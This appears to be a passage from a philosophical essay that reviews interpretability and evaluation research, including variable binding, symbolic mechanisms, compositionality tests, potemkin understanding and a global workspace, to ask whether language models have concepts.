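The researchers located the mechanism by running the network on two programs that differed only in the starting number, for example 3 and 8. They copied the internal activity at one place from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 3 to 8, that place carried the value. In later layers, the places where this worked were further along the chain, so the network was passing the value from *a* to *b* to *c*. In a more precise test, they swapped only the part of the activity that represents numbers, or only the part that represents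 variable names. The answer changed as they had predicted 92.2% of the time for numbers and 87.1% for names. The network therefore represented names and values separately and could pair a name with a new value or a value with a new name.

When the answer was on the first line, the model still often used its old shortcut, sending the digit straight to the end without following the chain. Testing it only on such programs would have produced perfect answers without showing whether it had learned binding.

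### Same token, different role

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama 3. They used the A-B-A and A-B-B patterns from the experiments with infants, but with random text tokens. The model had no special training for the task. After two complete examples, it finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

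Yang and colleagues found three sets of attention heads that work in sequence. Heads in early layers register whether the last item of each example repeats the first item or the second. Heads in middle layers use this to predict which role comes next. Heads in late layers then retrieve the token with that role in the unfinished example.

The evidence comes from pairs such as "plum pear plum" and "pear plum plum". Both end in "plum", but the last "plum" has role A in the first and role B in the second. When the researchers copied the early heads' output for the last "plum" from one sequence to the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that the other rule would give. The heads must have been representing the role, because the word was the same. When they disabled the most important heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, but they had to disable almost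 all of the less important ones to get the same effect.

The roles weren't completely abstract, because the heads' output still contained some information about which text token was involved. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

### Learning variables from varied data

An opponent of reduction could say that transformers succeed because their designers built in attention, which already compares and retrieves items. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training networks from scratch on similar sequences. They averaged a network's activity at the last item separately for the A-B-A and A-B-B examples. They then tried to change a sequence's role by subtracting the first average and adding the second. If the averages for two units were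 (2, 0) and (0, 3), activity of (2.1, 0.2) would become (0.1, 3.2). The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer for the other rule.

| What varied in training | Least varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
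| Text tokens that always had the same role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

In the last row, the networks got nearly perfect scores on ordinary tests at both extremes. If "plum" always has role A in training, a network can memorise that instead of comparing items. When Li and Webb reversed these roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies still succeeded. Some networks with small vocabularies developed the more general mechanism, but only when training continued long after their answers were already good.

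Flip rates stayed at 90% or more when the researchers removed any one of three transformer features that seem useful for handling symbols. The same signs of symbolic processing appeared in multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention.

These results fill a gap in the careful reductionist's case, because the networks acquired a way of representing roles by learning to predict, whereas Swaminathan and colleagues had to give their model its procedure for rebinding. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the networks had learned to implement symbols, and Yang and colleagues agree that their findings partly vindicate the claim that thought needs symbols. But if networks can learn to handle symbols from varied data, a predictive system doesn't need to have them built in. The tasks are still very simple, and nobody has used these methods to show that a model can put one thought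 inside another or represent what "every" applies to.

### Finding the parts of an unfamiliar rule

*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested whether models can discover how a whole depends on its parts. Each input was a string of four letters, such as ACEG, and each output was a grid of sixteen cells. Every position in the string had two possible letters and controlled four cells. A model received all sixteen strings with their grids and had to write a program that produced the grids.

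There is a simple way to do this. Comparing ACEG with BCEG reveals which cells depend on the first letter, and the same method works for the other three. A program that records what each letter does needs 40 entries, while one that just lists all the strings and grids needs 320. The researchers added 20 entries for each grid the program got wrong, then converted the total to a score:

score = 100 × (320 − entries) / 280

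A list scores 0 and a perfect program scores 100. A program with 60 entries and two wrong grids counts as having 100 entries, so it scores about 79.

| Model | Each letter controls a row | A square block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
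| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The comparison between strings is equally easy in every column of the table, so a model that understood how the parts worked should have scored about the same throughout. Instead, scores fell as the cells that belonged together became more scattered in the text. Even when each letter still controlled a row, most models did worse if the first letter no longer controlled the first row.

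Weak programming doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers described the random rule in words, the four models they checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time. But finding a hidden rule is harder than recombining parts one already has. Most people can understand a sentence they have never heard, but few could write down the grammar that makes this possible. The models also did better when they only had to produce grids for new strings. When letters controlled columns, for example, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% of the grids right, although its programs scored 0. The test is therefore good evidence that these models often miss structure in unfamiliar data, but weaker evidence that they can't recombine their representations. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones may do better.

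### Defining a concept and misapplying it

People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in her definition and in her poems. But a model could give the right definition and still go wrong in ways no person would. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

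"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that required it to produce or edit an example. It also misjudged whether something was an example in about 27.5% of cases. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 is the failure rate of guessing, which is wrong half the time.

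One weakness of the study is that the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They checked some of the models' errors and judged that no person who understood the concept would make them. But students often define an equilibrium in game theory correctly and then fail to find one. For the psychological biases, the researchers asked experts to label posts from an internet forum where people ask if they are overreacting, so some of the models' errors there might be reasonable disagreements with the experts.

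Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate the objection that a correct definition is too little evidence that a model understands a concept. They also tried requiring the model to classify several examples correctly first, but this improved the results only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone who is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

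The researchers also tested whether models are consistent. In one test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and was later asked to classify it. In a second, automated test, the model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them correctly or slightly incorrectly as instructed, and then graded its answers. In both tests, a score of 0 means the model was always consistent, and a score of 1 means it did no better than chance.

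| Model | Disagreement about its own examples | Disagreement about its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Average of nine models | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The researchers describe the automated result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may approve its own mistakes. But a disagreement doesn't always mean the model has misunderstood, since it may make an arithmetic error, or try to write a wrong answer and accidentally write a right one. The two columns also rank the models very differently, which would be surprising if both measured how coherent a model's concepts are.

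The newest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were reasoning models from January 2025. They rarely contradicted themselves when judging their own examples, but DeepSeek-R1 misapplied concepts it had defined correctly about as often as older models did. Like the person who thinks arthritis can occur in the muscles, a model that makes the same mistake whenever it uses a concept may have the concept but a mistaken conception of it. There is more reason to doubt that a single representation guides both answers when a model contradicts itself, as GPT-4o often did. The orbit network's answers raised a similar doubt because a different formula fit them in each sample. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the study's rates probably don't describe current ones.

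### What availability for report adds

Some of a language model's categories may affect only the next word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to separate these from representations that a model can report. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on the theory that a thought is conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

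The Jacobian lens measures which words a model is ready to output. It estimates how a piece of internal activity affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). As a simplified example, suppose that slightly strengthening some activity raises the model's score for the word "plum" by 0.5 in one context, 0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third, an average of 0.3. If the average for every other word is close to zero, the activity probably makes the model ready to output "plum", even if it doesn't do so this time.

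Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache describe it as occupying a band of the model's middle layers in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the mental activity people can access is special because they can describe it, control it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space functions similarly in language models, while most of the models' processing remains automatic. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation. They discussed the work with one of its researchers while the report was being revised, partly in response to their questions, so they weren't entirely outside reviewers.

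Being ready to say a word adds little to recognition, since Brandom's parrot is also ready to say "red". Being able to use a representation in reasoning adds much more. Suppose someone replaces a model's representation of a plum with one of a lemon. If the model then names a lemon, predicts a sour taste and suggests a different recipe, the same representation is guiding all three answers. This is close to what philosophers mean when they say that a concept recurs in different thoughts. If the plum representation can be active when the text hasn't mentioned plums, it also has some of the stimulus independence that Camp requires.

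However, concepts can be available without being bound together. A model that is ready to say "plum", "pear" and "ripe" may still not represent which fruit is ripe. The lens identifies representations by the words they promote, so it could also miss concepts that have no word of their own. None of this requires a model to be conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space* notes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

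### Features, facts and principles

Some philosophers use evidence about models' internal mechanisms to decide whether models understand anything. In "Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz say that understanding consists in seeing connections, and distinguish three levels of it. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms a feature, a direction in its internal activity that connects the different ways something can appear. It understands the state of the world when it learns factual connections between features and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a compact mechanism that accounts for them.

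Beckmann and Queloz's lowest level seems too easy to reach. A network that may do nothing but classify photographs also forms directions for plums seen from different angles. A feature comes closer to being a concept when the model can bind it to different things and reason with it, abilities that Beckmann and Queloz place partly at the higher levels. They add that models often run several mechanisms in parallel, some general and some crude. Wu and colleagues' network, with its leftover shortcut, is an example. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that asking how these unusual minds work is more useful than asking whether they understand.

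### Giving reasons

For an inferentialist such as Brandom, a model has the concept of a haiku only if it can treat its own judgements as having consequences. Chatbots can state what follows from a claim and defend it when asked, so they do far more than a parrot repeating words. But it is unclear whether they are committed to anything they say. If a person defines a haiku and then accepts a poem that breaks the definition, she has to give up either the definition or the judgement, and other people can hold her to that. A model may accept the criticism and make the same mistake in the next conversation.

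People are inconsistent too, so the difference is partly one of degree, and it also depends on the model. Castellano's test for having a concept was whether a thinker spontaneously corrects her own mistakes. GPT-4o identified the failed rhyme only when asked about it, while a reasoning model may check its answer before giving it. Brandom could still say that commitment requires a lasting participant whom others can hold responsible, and a model's separate conversations don't obviously provide one.

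Xu and colleagues appeal to a related theory, that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking, and take their results to support the claim that language models have meaning in this sense. But they mostly measured similarity, which is symmetrical, while inference usually isn't. "It's a plum" implies "it's a fruit" but not the reverse, even though the similarity between plum and fruit is the same in both directions. Their results therefore better support the claim that models organise categories as people do than the claim that models draw the same conclusions.

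### Words without plums

Others doubt that text alone could make a representation be about plums. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens to messages passing through a cable between two islands. It learns to predict the replies so well that it can take over one side of the conversation. But when an islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

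Today's models can often give sensible advice about situations that nobody has described before, so more can be learned from text than the octopus example implies. This doesn't settle whether a model's advice on a bear attack is about bears. Harnad would say that it isn't if the model has only read text, because such a model has learned no categories directly. Many recent models also learn from images, which gives them detectors of the kind he requires. To reach the same conclusion about those models, he would need to explain why input from a camera doesn't count as input from an eye does.

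Text may also connect a reader to things she hasn't encountered herself. In "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that models which only predict text can't represent plums, because all their tasks concern words. He thought chatbots were more likely to represent such things, since they may have tasks that concern the rest of the world, such as helping a customer get the right parcel. They could then share people's concepts without perceiving anything, just as a patient with false beliefs about arthritis can still think about arthritis because she relies on how doctors use the word.

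Butlin's distinction between tasks is harder to apply than it looks. Representing how unripe plums taste helps a model predict the end of a sentence about one, so it isn't obvious that the task concerns only words. But if he is right, the case for concepts is stronger in systems that now order goods and run experiments than in the model they started from, even if their representations are nearly the same. The comparison with the patient is also incomplete. She can accept her doctor's correction and use the word differently from then on. A chatbot can also accept a correction, but it may not retain it after the conversation unless its developers retrain it or give it a lasting memory.
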